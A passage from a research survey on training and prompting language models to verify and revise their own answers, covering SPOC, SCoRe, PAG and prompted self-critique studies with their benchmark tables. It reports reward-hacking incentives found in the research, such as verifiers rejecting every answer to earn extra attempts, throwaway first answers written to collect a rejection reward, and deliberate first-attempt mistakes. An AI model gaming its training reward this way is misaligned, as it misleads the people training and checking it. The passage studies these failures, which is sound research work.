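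SPOC adds no tokens to the vocabulary. It builds on Llama 3 models, whose chat format already has two tokens for ending a message. Meta defines the end-of-message token as a possible stopping point, where the model can call a tool before continuing, while the end-of-turn token ends the model's whole turn. In Zhao and colleagues' sample transcript, every message ends with the end-of-message token except the last, which ends with the end-of-turn token. After a verification, the choice between these two tokens serves the same purpose as ReVISE's choice between refining and ending.

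Since solutions and verifications share one header, the model can tell which role comes next only from the context. After finishing a solution, it writes a verification between plain-text reflection tags and ends it with "Yes" or "No". The role prompt in the user's message asks for a reflection after each attempt and a rewritten solution after a "No". "Spontaneous" therefore means that nobody intervenes between the turns, although the prompt sets out the procedure at the start.

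### Verifications written with the answer in view

Chat models don't alternate between proposing and verifying by default, so Zhao and colleagues first fine-tune them on examples. To make these examples, they sample several solutions from the base model for each problem in NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, and check the final answers with a program. They discard problems that the model always or never solves, since these provide no pair of right and wrong solutions.

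The same base model then writes a verification of a sampled solution, with a correct sample next to it. The prompt asks for the error in two sentences or less, and tells the model not to solve the problem or reveal that it is comparing two solutions. This produces two kinds of training sequence:

- a problem, a wrong solution, a verification ending in "No", and a correct solution;
- a problem, a right solution, and a verification ending in "Yes".

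The loss excludes the wrong solutions. Zhao and colleagues also reweight the two kinds of sequence to about the same scale, which made the verdicts more accurate and the later reinforcement learning more stable. Without this balance, a model could reduce its loss by favouring the more common verdict.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same trick. A model that can't reliably criticise an attempt from scratch can often find the gap when it also has a reference solution, so the criticisms it writes with the reference can serve as training targets. However, this trains the model to name errors it may be unable to find without the reference.

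In a sample transcript from Zhao and colleagues, the verification reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. The problem asks for a, given that a, b and 2009 form an increasing geometric sequence with an integer ratio. The 70-billion-parameter model treats 2009 as prime, although it is 7² × 41, and answers 1. The verification correctly ends in "No", but it attributes the error to the true assumption that the square of the ratio must divide 2009 and never mentions the false claim that 2009 is prime. The second attempt factorises 2009 correctly and gets the right answer, 41. Reinforcement learning would not correct this kind of mistake in the verification, because SPOC's reward for it depends only on the "Yes" or "No".

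### A reward for every message

In the second phase, the model samples whole sequences, and an answer checker marks each solution as right or wrong. A verification counts as correct if its verdict agrees with the checker. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a game between two players with shared weights and compare three ways of rewarding them. Each cell gives the proposer's reward, then the verifier's:

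| Reward scheme | Right solution, correct verdict | Right solution, mistaken verdict | Wrong solution, correct verdict | Wrong solution, mistaken verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corr | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Last | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| All | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Last and All also reward right solutions only if the final solution in the sequence is right.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Under Corr, the proposer earns 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, and the verifier earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a mistaken one, regardless of what the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore a right solution with a correct verdict. Under Last and All, the verifier's reward does not depend on its verdict, so a right solution with a mistaken verdict is also an equilibrium.

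This argument is sound but proves little about trained models. Under Corr, neither player's reward depends on the other's choice, so the game amounts to two separate tests. The table also assumes that each player can choose to be correct, but a real verifier is often unsure. If a solution is right with probability q, given everything the verifier can detect, then "Yes" earns q on average and "No" earns 1 − q, so "No" has the higher expected reward only if q is below 0.5. As the proposer improves, fewer solutions have a q below 0.5, and a verifier that is poor at detecting errors maximizes its expected reward by answering "Yes" to nearly everything.

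The experiments with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 favour Corr only weakly:

| Reward scheme | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 (40 problems) | AIME 2024 (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 52.2 | 22.5 | 3.3 |
| Corr | 61.0 | 32.5 | 6.7 |
| Last | 59.8 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| All | 58.4 | 35.0 | 6.7 |

Last does worse than Corr on two of the three benchmarks, as Zhao and colleagues write. They say the same of All, but All does worse only on MATH-500, ties on AIME and does better on AMC. On MATH-500, Corr solves six more problems than Last and thirteen more than All. Each figure comes from one answer per problem, and an accuracy near 60% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, or 11 problems, from chance alone.

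The default training algorithm, RAFT, samples several sequences per problem, picks one whose last solution is right and trains the model to imitate its correct messages. Zhao and colleagues also tried a variant of RLOO, which learns from every sequence. It compares each message with the other samples at the same turn:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the message's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards at that turn. If three of four first solutions are right, μ is 0.75 and σ is 0.43, so each right solution gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes the wrong solution less likely, which RAFT never does directly.

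### Most of the gain comes before the first check

On MATH-500, SPOC with RAFT had the following accuracies. Plain RAFT is the baseline without SPOC's alternating turns.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.2 | 65.8 | 75.6 |
| Plain RAFT | 55.2 | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| SPOC, after the first solution | 59.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| SPOC, after the second solution | 61.0 | 77.4 | 77.8 |

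The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gained 8.8 points in total, 6.8 of them in its first solution. For Llama 3.1 70B, the first solution accounts for 11.2 of the 11.6 points. Further turns produced no lasting gain. The smaller model wrote up to six solutions to a problem, but its accuracy rose to 61.2% after the third and then fell back to 61.0%.

SPOC's first solutions also beat plain RAFT's by 3.8 and 2.8 points on the two Llama 3.1 models. Practice at verifying may have improved the proposer, since the two roles share weights, but SPOC also used different fine-tuning data and a different prompt. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training that switches to having the model judge its own outputs when its progress as a proposer stalls, and credits this phase with faster convergence and better answers.

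*First Try Matters* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that reason at length before answering. Depending on the benchmark, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

SPOC's most dramatic results are less impressive than they look. With RLOO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate that model's reasoning) rose from 62.6% to 87.2% on MATH-500. But Zhao and colleagues measured the 62.6% using Llama's chat format, and the original model scored 88.9% with the format it was built for, so training mainly made up for the wrong format. The 70-billion-parameter version did improve on AIME 2024, scoring 76.7% against 65.9% for the original model in its own format, but that exam has only 30 problems.

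### What the verifier lets through

An appendix to the SPOC paper breaks down the first verdicts on MATH-500:

| Verifier | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Correct verdicts | Score for always saying "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 266 of 295 | 70 of 205 | 80.2% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 385 of 385 | 100 of 115 | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 385 of 389 | 87 of 111 | 81.8% | 77.8% |

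The three verifiers have almost the same accuracy, but only the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, is much use as a critic. It accepts 34% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Llama 3.1 70B never rejects a right answer but accepts 87% of wrong ones, so with 80.0% accuracy it gets only 15 more verdicts right than it would by always saying "Yes". On the F1 measure used for LaSeR, the 8-billion-parameter verifier scores 76 and Llama 3.1 70B scores 23.

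A stronger proposer's mistakes are harder to spot, but the training probably contributes as well. When a problem has a successful sample, RAFT trains the model on a sequence that ends in a correct solution. Such a sequence can include a correct "No" only if the model first gave a wrong solution and then corrected it. A model that usually succeeds on its first attempt will rarely produce a sequence like that, so nearly all the verdicts it is trained on are "Yes".

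On AIME 2024, Llama 3.1 70B got only 7 of 30 problems right, but its verifier still accepted 25 of the answers, and only a third of its verdicts were correct. The 8B model's verifier instead rejected all 30 answers, including the only right one, so 96.7% of its verdicts were correct.

The number of rejections does not match the number of second attempts in the paper's turn-by-turn results:

| Model | Answers rejected (right + wrong) | Second attempts (after right + after wrong) |
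|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 + 135 = 164 | 29 + 79 = 108 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 + 15 = 15 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 + 24 = 28 | 4 + 20 = 24 |

Some responses may have hit the 6,144-token limit before finishing another solution, which could explain the missing attempts. The limit can't explain the ten second attempts that Llama 3.1 70B made after right answers, since its verifier supposedly passed every right answer. The two tables may come from different runs or count verdicts differently, but Zhao and colleagues do not say. In the last verification of the sample transcript, the model calls the solution correct but omits the required "Yes", so counting verdicts can require interpretation.

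In the paper's turn-by-turn counts, the 8-billion-parameter model revised 79 wrong answers and corrected 18 of them. It also wrongly rejected 29 right answers and made 8 of them wrong, which left a net gain of ten problems. The model verified only 22 of its 108 second solutions, possibly because the fine-tuning sequences that begin with a wrong solution end at the corrected one without checking it.

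### Why second attempts turn into copies

Llama 3.1 70B rarely revises because its verifier rarely objects. Other systems require a second attempt every time, and they tend to produce one that is nearly identical to the first. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied this collapse at Google DeepMind. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a problem from MATH-500, then asked it to correct any error in its answer without telling it whether there was one. All figures are percentages of the 500 problems:

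| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| fine-tuning on wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| the same, plus right–right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe (their method) | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the model changed over three times as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right solutions mostly made it less likely to change its answers. When the training data also included pairs in which both solutions were right, no second attempt changed whether an answer was correct.

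The wrong solutions in the pairs came from the original model, so as fine-tuning continued, the model got better at correcting those old mistakes and worse at correcting its own new ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling fresh first attempts throughout training.

But ordinary reinforcement learning also collapsed. The model can earn a high reward for the second attempt by learning to find and repair mistakes, or by writing the best first answer it can and repeating it. Both earn about the same reward on the training problems, and repetition is easier to learn.

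SCoRe makes repetition less attractive in two stages. The first maximises

r(y₂) − β · KL(first attempts ‖ the original model's first attempts)

where r(y₂) is 1 for a right second attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and KL measures how far the distribution of first attempts has moved from the original. A large β holds the first attempts almost fixed, so the model can earn more only by improving the second. The other stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

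b = α · [r(y₂) − r(y₁)]

With α = 2, the second attempt earns 1 + 2 = 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for repeating a right one, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. In principle, this could encourage deliberate mistakes if training credits the first attempt with the total for both, because a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 3, while two right answers would earn 2. The results on MATH show no sign of this, since first attempts scored 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

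The gain between attempts was 4.4 points for the full method, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage. SCoRe also helped Gemini 1.0 Pro with programming, where its second attempts at the HumanEval problems scored 12.2 points higher than its first. The method can work poorly with smaller models. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), the penalty on changing first attempts drove the reward to zero, except in a model that had already been fine-tuned for correction.

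### PAG: revise only after an objection

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, try to prevent the collapse without SCoRe's first stage. The name stands for "policy as generative verifier", where "policy" means the proposer. As in SPOC, one model has both roles, but a new user message marks each change of role. The message after the first solution contains instructions to check each step, explain any mistake, and end with "The answer is wrong" or "The answer is correct". The program requests another solution only if the model ends with "wrong". In most of the experiments, it stops after two solutions.

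Under this rule, the model gets little reward for repeating its first answer. Suppose 62% of its first answers are right. If it has to write a second attempt every time, copying the first gets an average reward of 0.62. Under PAG, the model writes a second attempt only when it has judged the first wrong. With the error rates that Jiang and colleagues report for a trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, about 30 of every 100 answers go back for revision, and only five or six of those are right, so copying gets an average reward of about 0.18. During training, the model kept changing its answers under PAG, whereas it quickly stopped under ordinary two-attempt training. It also stopped when Jiang and colleagues changed PAG to revise every time.

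The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over 32 samples per problem. If the verifier accepts the first answer, that is also the final answer. Jiang and colleagues wrote their own version of SCoRe because the original code is not public.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, first | Llama 3 8B, final | Qwen2.5 1.5B, first | Qwen2.5 1.5B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.7 | 26.6 | 53.2 | 52.4 |
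| one attempt | 32.4 | 32.4 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| two attempts every time | 33.3 | 35.4 | 62.1 | 64.0 |
| SCoRe | 32.0 | 35.2 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| PAG | 35.1 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 65.2 |

PAG gives the best final accuracy for both models, but by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Ordinary two-attempt training did as well as SCoRe here even though its second attempts had largely collapsed, so the collapse lowers accuracy less than its name suggests. On Llama 3, PAG leads because its first answers are better, since revision added 1.6 points for PAG and 3.2 for SCoRe. Zhao's and Jiang's groups both compare their systems with a concurrent method from *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, 2025), which also trains one model to judge and refine its answers. Jiang's group lists that method's published result for Llama 3 8B as a rise from 25.0% to 29.4%.

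PAG rewards each message separately, much like SPOC's Corr, and passes no credit back from later turns to earlier ones. Three experiments show what happens otherwise:

- When later rewards also counted for the verifier, it called every answer wrong, because each rejection bought another chance to earn a reward.
- When only the last message earned a reward, it called every answer correct, and revision stopped.
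- When the first solution earned nothing, Jiang and colleagues found that the model had an incentive to write a throwaway answer, collect the verifier's reward for rejecting it, and solve the problem on the second attempt.

These failures support rewarding each role for its own message more strongly than SPOC's small differences between reward schemes do. They may also depend on the training set-up, since Jiang and colleagues used no penalty for drifting from the starting model, while SPOC has one.

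On MATH-500, PAG's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier accepts 34% of wrong answers and rejects 9% of right ones, while the 7-billion-parameter verifier accepts 24% and rejects 6%. Training raised the smaller model's verdict accuracy from 30.3% to 81.7%, but part of that rise must come from learning to give a verdict in the required form. Before training, the model called only 53% of right answers correct and 4% of wrong answers wrong, which is much worse than guessing, probably because it often gave no usable verdict.

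The 7-billion-parameter PAG model and SPOC's Llama 3.1 70B solve similar shares of MATH-500 on the first attempt, 80.3% and 77.0%, but PAG's verifier catches 76% of the wrong answers and SPOC's catches 13%. So a model can be a strong proposer and still catch most of its own wrong answers. PAG's verifier checks the solution step by step before giving a verdict, whereas SPOC's learned from explanations of at most two sentences. PAG also learns from unsuccessful samples, which RAFT mostly discards. The base models differ too, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

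Verification at test time matters less for PAG than its design suggests. When Jiang and colleagues removed the verifier from a trained model and let it revise its answer every time, its accuracy with up to eight attempts approached that of the full system. Training with a verifier had apparently taught the proposer much of what it needed to revise answers without one.

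## Self-checking by prompt alone

SPOC, SCoRe and PAG all train the model to check or revise its work. Most users can't train the model, so they ask it in a second prompt to review its answer. This only makes sense if a model that failed to solve a problem can still tell that its solution is wrong.

### Is checking easier than solving?

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with the basic arithmetical operations to make 24. The numbers 1, 7, 9 and 11 have 24 possible orders, 64 ways to fill the three gaps with operations, and five ways to place the brackets. That makes 7,680 expressions, though many are equivalent. Checking the proposal (1 + 11) × (9 − 7) takes three calculations and a check that each number appears once.

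A long addition is harder to check. Suppose the model writes 347 + 589 + 268 = 1,194. The last digit is right, so a quick look doesn't catch the error. To find that the total should be 1,204, the critic has to add the numbers again, which is the task the model just got wrong. If the second total is different, at least one of the two is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, trace much of the optimism about self-critique to the classical argument from computational complexity that verifying a solution should be easier than generating one. They object that this argument is about how much work an algorithm needs, and a language model may not be running an algorithm. If the model answers by something like approximate retrieval, it may find it hard to check a solution that a program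 could check quickly.

### GPT-4 as guesser, verifier and critique writer

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 instances each of four tasks with answers that a program can check:

- the Game of 24;
- graph colouring, which means giving each point in a small network a colour so that no two connected points match, with a limited number of colours;
- Blocksworld, which asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges some blocks;
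- Mystery Blocksworld, the same kind of planning problem with the actions disguised under unrelated words such as "succumb".

GPT-4 acts as guesser, verifier and critique writer. It proposes a solution, then checks it in a separate query. If it accepts the solution, the loop stops. Otherwise, its critique and the full history of attempts go into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

To separate these jobs, the researchers handed the last two to a sound verifier, a program that makes no mistakes. They varied whether it reported only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. In the barest version, the program sent GPT-4 the original question again and again, with no feedback or history, until it got a right answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

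| | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier: "wrong" only | Sound verifier: first error | Sound verifier: every error | Same question, 15 tries | Same question, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

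Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. The drop in graph colouring, from 16 to 2, is convincing, but the other two drops were only two and four problems.

The verifier's error rates explain this. Stechly and colleagues measured them on a larger set of solutions, most of which they had constructed to be right, slightly wrong or random. They call rejecting a right answer a "false negative", but the table uses the terms from earlier sections.

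| | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Correct verdicts | Score for always rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

(The Blocksworld row does not add up. Its two error rates imply 82.4% correct verdicts, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

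GPT-4 was worse at verifying graph colourings than a program that rejects everything. It rejected correct colourings so often that, at the same rate, about 15 of its 16 right first answers would go back for revision. In its written critiques of 100 correct colourings, it invented a connection in 72, typically by picking two points of the same colour and claiming that they were joined.

### How much the critique's content matters

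When the sound verifier checked the answers, more detailed feedback changed the results on three of the tasks by at most four problems in a hundred, and simply asking the model again 25 times beat every kind of feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a reliable way to pick out a correct one.

Blocksworld doesn't fit that conclusion. Feedback that named the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 tries without feedback. This is probably because a plan fails at a particular move for a particular reason, so the model can keep the moves before it. Knowing that two connected points in a network share a colour is much less help in recolouring it.

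The results also depend on how the prompt asks for the check and on what is being checked. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before its verdict, false rejections in the Game of 24 fell from 20.7% to 4.3% and false acceptances from 10.4% to 0.2%. The full self-checking loop then solved 32% of the puzzles instead of 3%, close to the 38% with a sound verifier, although the checks used 17 times as many output tokens. In graph colouring, the false rejection rate was still 60.2% after the same change, and the loop solved nothing. Both checks are trivial for a program, but GPT-4 could manage the three small calculations in the Game of 24 and could not go through a graph's list of connections without missing or inventing some.

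### Reasoning questions without a checking program

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on ordinary benchmark questions. They prompted the model for an answer, then for a review of that answer, and then for a new answer in light of the review. One of the benchmarks was CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

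| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Accuracy fell in every row. Some of the drops are small, and the GPT-4 and Llama rows are based on only 200 questions each, but the drops for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option, and the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant.

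Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the known answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. On multiple-choice questions, such help greatly improves the score of even a model that guesses, because it can rule out an option each time its answer is marked wrong.

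Other gains came from a weak first prompt. In one constrained-writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, partly because the feedback prompt spelled out requirements that the first prompt had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the first prompt, the model's first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### When a revision loop lowers accuracy

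Self-correction can lower accuracy even if the critic is much better than chance. Let

- a be the share of first answers that are right;
- d the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects (1 minus the false acceptance rate);
- k the share of those that revision repairs;
- f the false rejection rate;
- s the share of falsely rejected answers that revision spoils.

One round of checking and revising changes accuracy by

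Δ = (1 − a) · d · k − a · f · s

In an invented example, a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. Its critic rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Revision corrects 30% of the rejected wrong answers and makes half of the rejected right ones wrong.

| | Answers | Critic rejects | Revision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10 | 6 | 1.8 become right |
| Right | 90 | 9 | 4.5 become wrong |

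Accuracy falls from 90% to 87.3%. The critic is six times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but there are nine times as many right answers, so most of its rejections are mistakes. Setting Δ to zero gives the accuracy at which the loop breaks even:

a* = d·k / (d·k + f·s) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.05) ≈ 78%

This critic helps when the model's initial accuracy is below 78% and does harm when it is higher. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so the critic had only nine wrong answers out of 200 to correct.

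In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems, and a separate call to the same model reviewed each solution. The reviewer rejected 41 of the 48 wrong answers but also 18 of the 52 right ones. Revision corrected nine wrong answers and made three right ones wrong, so accuracy rose to 58%, which is not a statistically significant gain.

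The damage was small only because the proposer mostly kept its right answers when the critic rejected them. It returned the same answer in 15 of the 18 false rejections and changed to a wrong one in the other three. If it had changed to a wrong answer in all 18, accuracy would have dropped to 43%. At the rates Tanveer measured, the loop breaks even at a starting accuracy of about 76%, and a model that starts at 90% would lose about three points. These estimates are rough, since the rates would shift on easier problems.

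The reviewer saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which could have made correct solutions look incomplete. But gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, reviewed the same shortened text and rejected only one correct answer.

### Newer models gain more, mainly where answers are easy to check

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are several generations old. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the experiment on five newer models in June 2026. SAT problems ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions. Each table cell gives accuracy before and after self-correction.

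| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro Preview; 2.5 Pro on HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

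Scores rise in every entry of this table, whereas they fell in every row of Huang and colleagues' results. The gains on SAT are large, and at most 2.1% of all answers changed from right to wrong. Like graph colouring, SAT is hard to solve but easy to check, so newer models seem to benefit from this asymmetry, which GPT-4 failed to exploit. Within BBEH, gains also tended to be larger on tasks that two other language models rated as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

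The HLE gains are less impressive than they look. Claude Haiku started with 11.0% of its answers right, then changed 77% of those (8.5 percentage points) to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong answers. This looks more like answering again than like checking. By the formula above, a critic with these rates raises accuracy only when starting accuracy is below about 14%, so Haiku gained only because it started with so few right answers.

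Part of the improvement may also come from extra computation. Self-correction used two or three calls where the baseline used one, and Stav and colleagues did not compare it with using the same number of calls to sample several answers and take a vote. They also found cases of compulsive revision. In Codenames, a word-association game, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

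Two other papers suggest that models are often worse at repairing wrong answers than at detecting them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that on one question-answering task, five models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, yet accuracy hardly changed. On film-review ratings, where correctness is more subjective, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which covers both self-correction and debate, found that after a model flagged a wrong answer, its replacement was also wrong 53% to 94% of the time, so k in the formula is between 6% and 47%.

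### Models that check themselves unprompted

Reasoning models often stop in the middle of an answer to reconsider, without anyone asking. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, measured how well this works. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error in that opening, for example by changing an overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay, and the first model continued as if it had written the whole thing. These are accuracies on GSM8K:

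| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

R1 nearly always recovered. The two large chat models recovered in just under half of cases, so models can have some ability to self-correct without special training. QwQ did much worse when another model had written the opening, and Silver and colleagues suspect that its checking depends on text in its own style. They also warn that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural ones, which tend to be plausible to the model that made them.

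Real changes of approach seem less useful in small models. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found that they seldom changed approach mid-solution, and usually did so on problems they got wrong anyway. Prompting them to reconsider raised their accuracy on crossword clues from 9.65% to 10.15%.

A model that already corrects itself while reasoning has fewer errors left to find when prompted to check its answer. That may be why Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained only 1.4 points on BBEH's open questions while DeepSeek V3.1 gained nearly 12, although Gemini also started with a higher score and so had less room to improve. Few studies have tested this on the strongest current reasoning models, so it is unclear whether a prompted check still helps them outside easily verified tasks.

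### The same error in someone else's words

In all these experiments, a model assesses text that it wrote, which may itself be a handicap. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) is an early source for the terms self-preference, when a model favours its own outputs over texts by others, and self-recognition, when it can tell them apart. Self-preference is legitimate when the model's own answer is better, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that this explains much of the self-preference of capable models. Harmful self-preference persists on questions that the model gets wrong, where a critic matters most, though long reasoning before the verdict reduces it.

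These comparisons use different texts, so quality and style can get in the way. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, instead placed an identical error either in the model's own turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which it replied. The "self-correction blind spot" is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

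One Llama model reached the right answer 55.6% of the time when an error was in the user's message, but 36.3% when the same error was in its own turn. The relative drop, called the blind spot, is 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 35%. The average blind spot across 14 open chat models was 64.5%. The models corrected the same errors when they were in a user's message, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

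But the two conditions differ in more than who appears to have written the error. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, whereas after writing "The answer is 3" itself, it can end its turn, since nobody has asked it to check. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the conversation. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that much of it is a failure to start checking. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since typical chat datasets contain almost no examples of someone noticing and correcting a mistake.

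The 64.5% also applies only to planted errors. Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so most natural errors go undetected even when the speaker changes.

### Does a fresh context help?

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did ask for a check in every condition. Models wrote patches for real software bugs, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the project's own tests determined which patches worked. AUROC, the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a broken one, depended on where the patch appeared:

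| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| in the same response that contained the patch | 0.89 |
| in its next turn | 0.92 |
| in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message | 0.99 |

The drop came mostly from inflated ratings for broken patches. When a model rated another model's patches, all three formats gave 0.99, so prompt layout alone doesn't explain the drop.

Khullar and colleagues also told the model who had written the code. In a related test on insecure patches, the stated author typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten when the patch appeared in a fresh context. The bias therefore seems to depend more on the transcript than on any claim about authorship. In that test, giving one model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias, but moving the patch to a new conversation avoided it. This fits the earlier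 result from Chen and colleagues, whose models rejected a false claim far more often when it appeared in a system message than in their own reasoning.

A fresh context doesn't always make such a difference. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found.

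| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| new session, with only the finished text | 28.6% |
| same session, one review | 27.1% |
| new session, with the original request included | 23.8% |
| same session, second review after the first | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review in the original session could easily be due to chance. Song first reported a significant advantage over both, then withdrew that claim in a revised version after excluding one run's records, which might not have been genuine model output. Even the best of these reviews found only about 28% of the planted errors.

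Khullar's fresh context removed a bias towards approval, but a critic can also wrongly reject correct answers. Tanveer's self-reviewer rejected 35% of the right answers even though it worked in a separate call from the proposer. A new conversation can stop a model from favouring its earlier work, but it does not make the model better at solving the problem.

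## Training a model to verify its own answers

SPOC and PAG train checking together with solving and revising, so their results can't show the effect of checking practice alone. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, from February 2026, separates solving from checking. The researchers reward one copy of a model only for solving problems and another only for judging its own solutions, then test both copies at both jobs.

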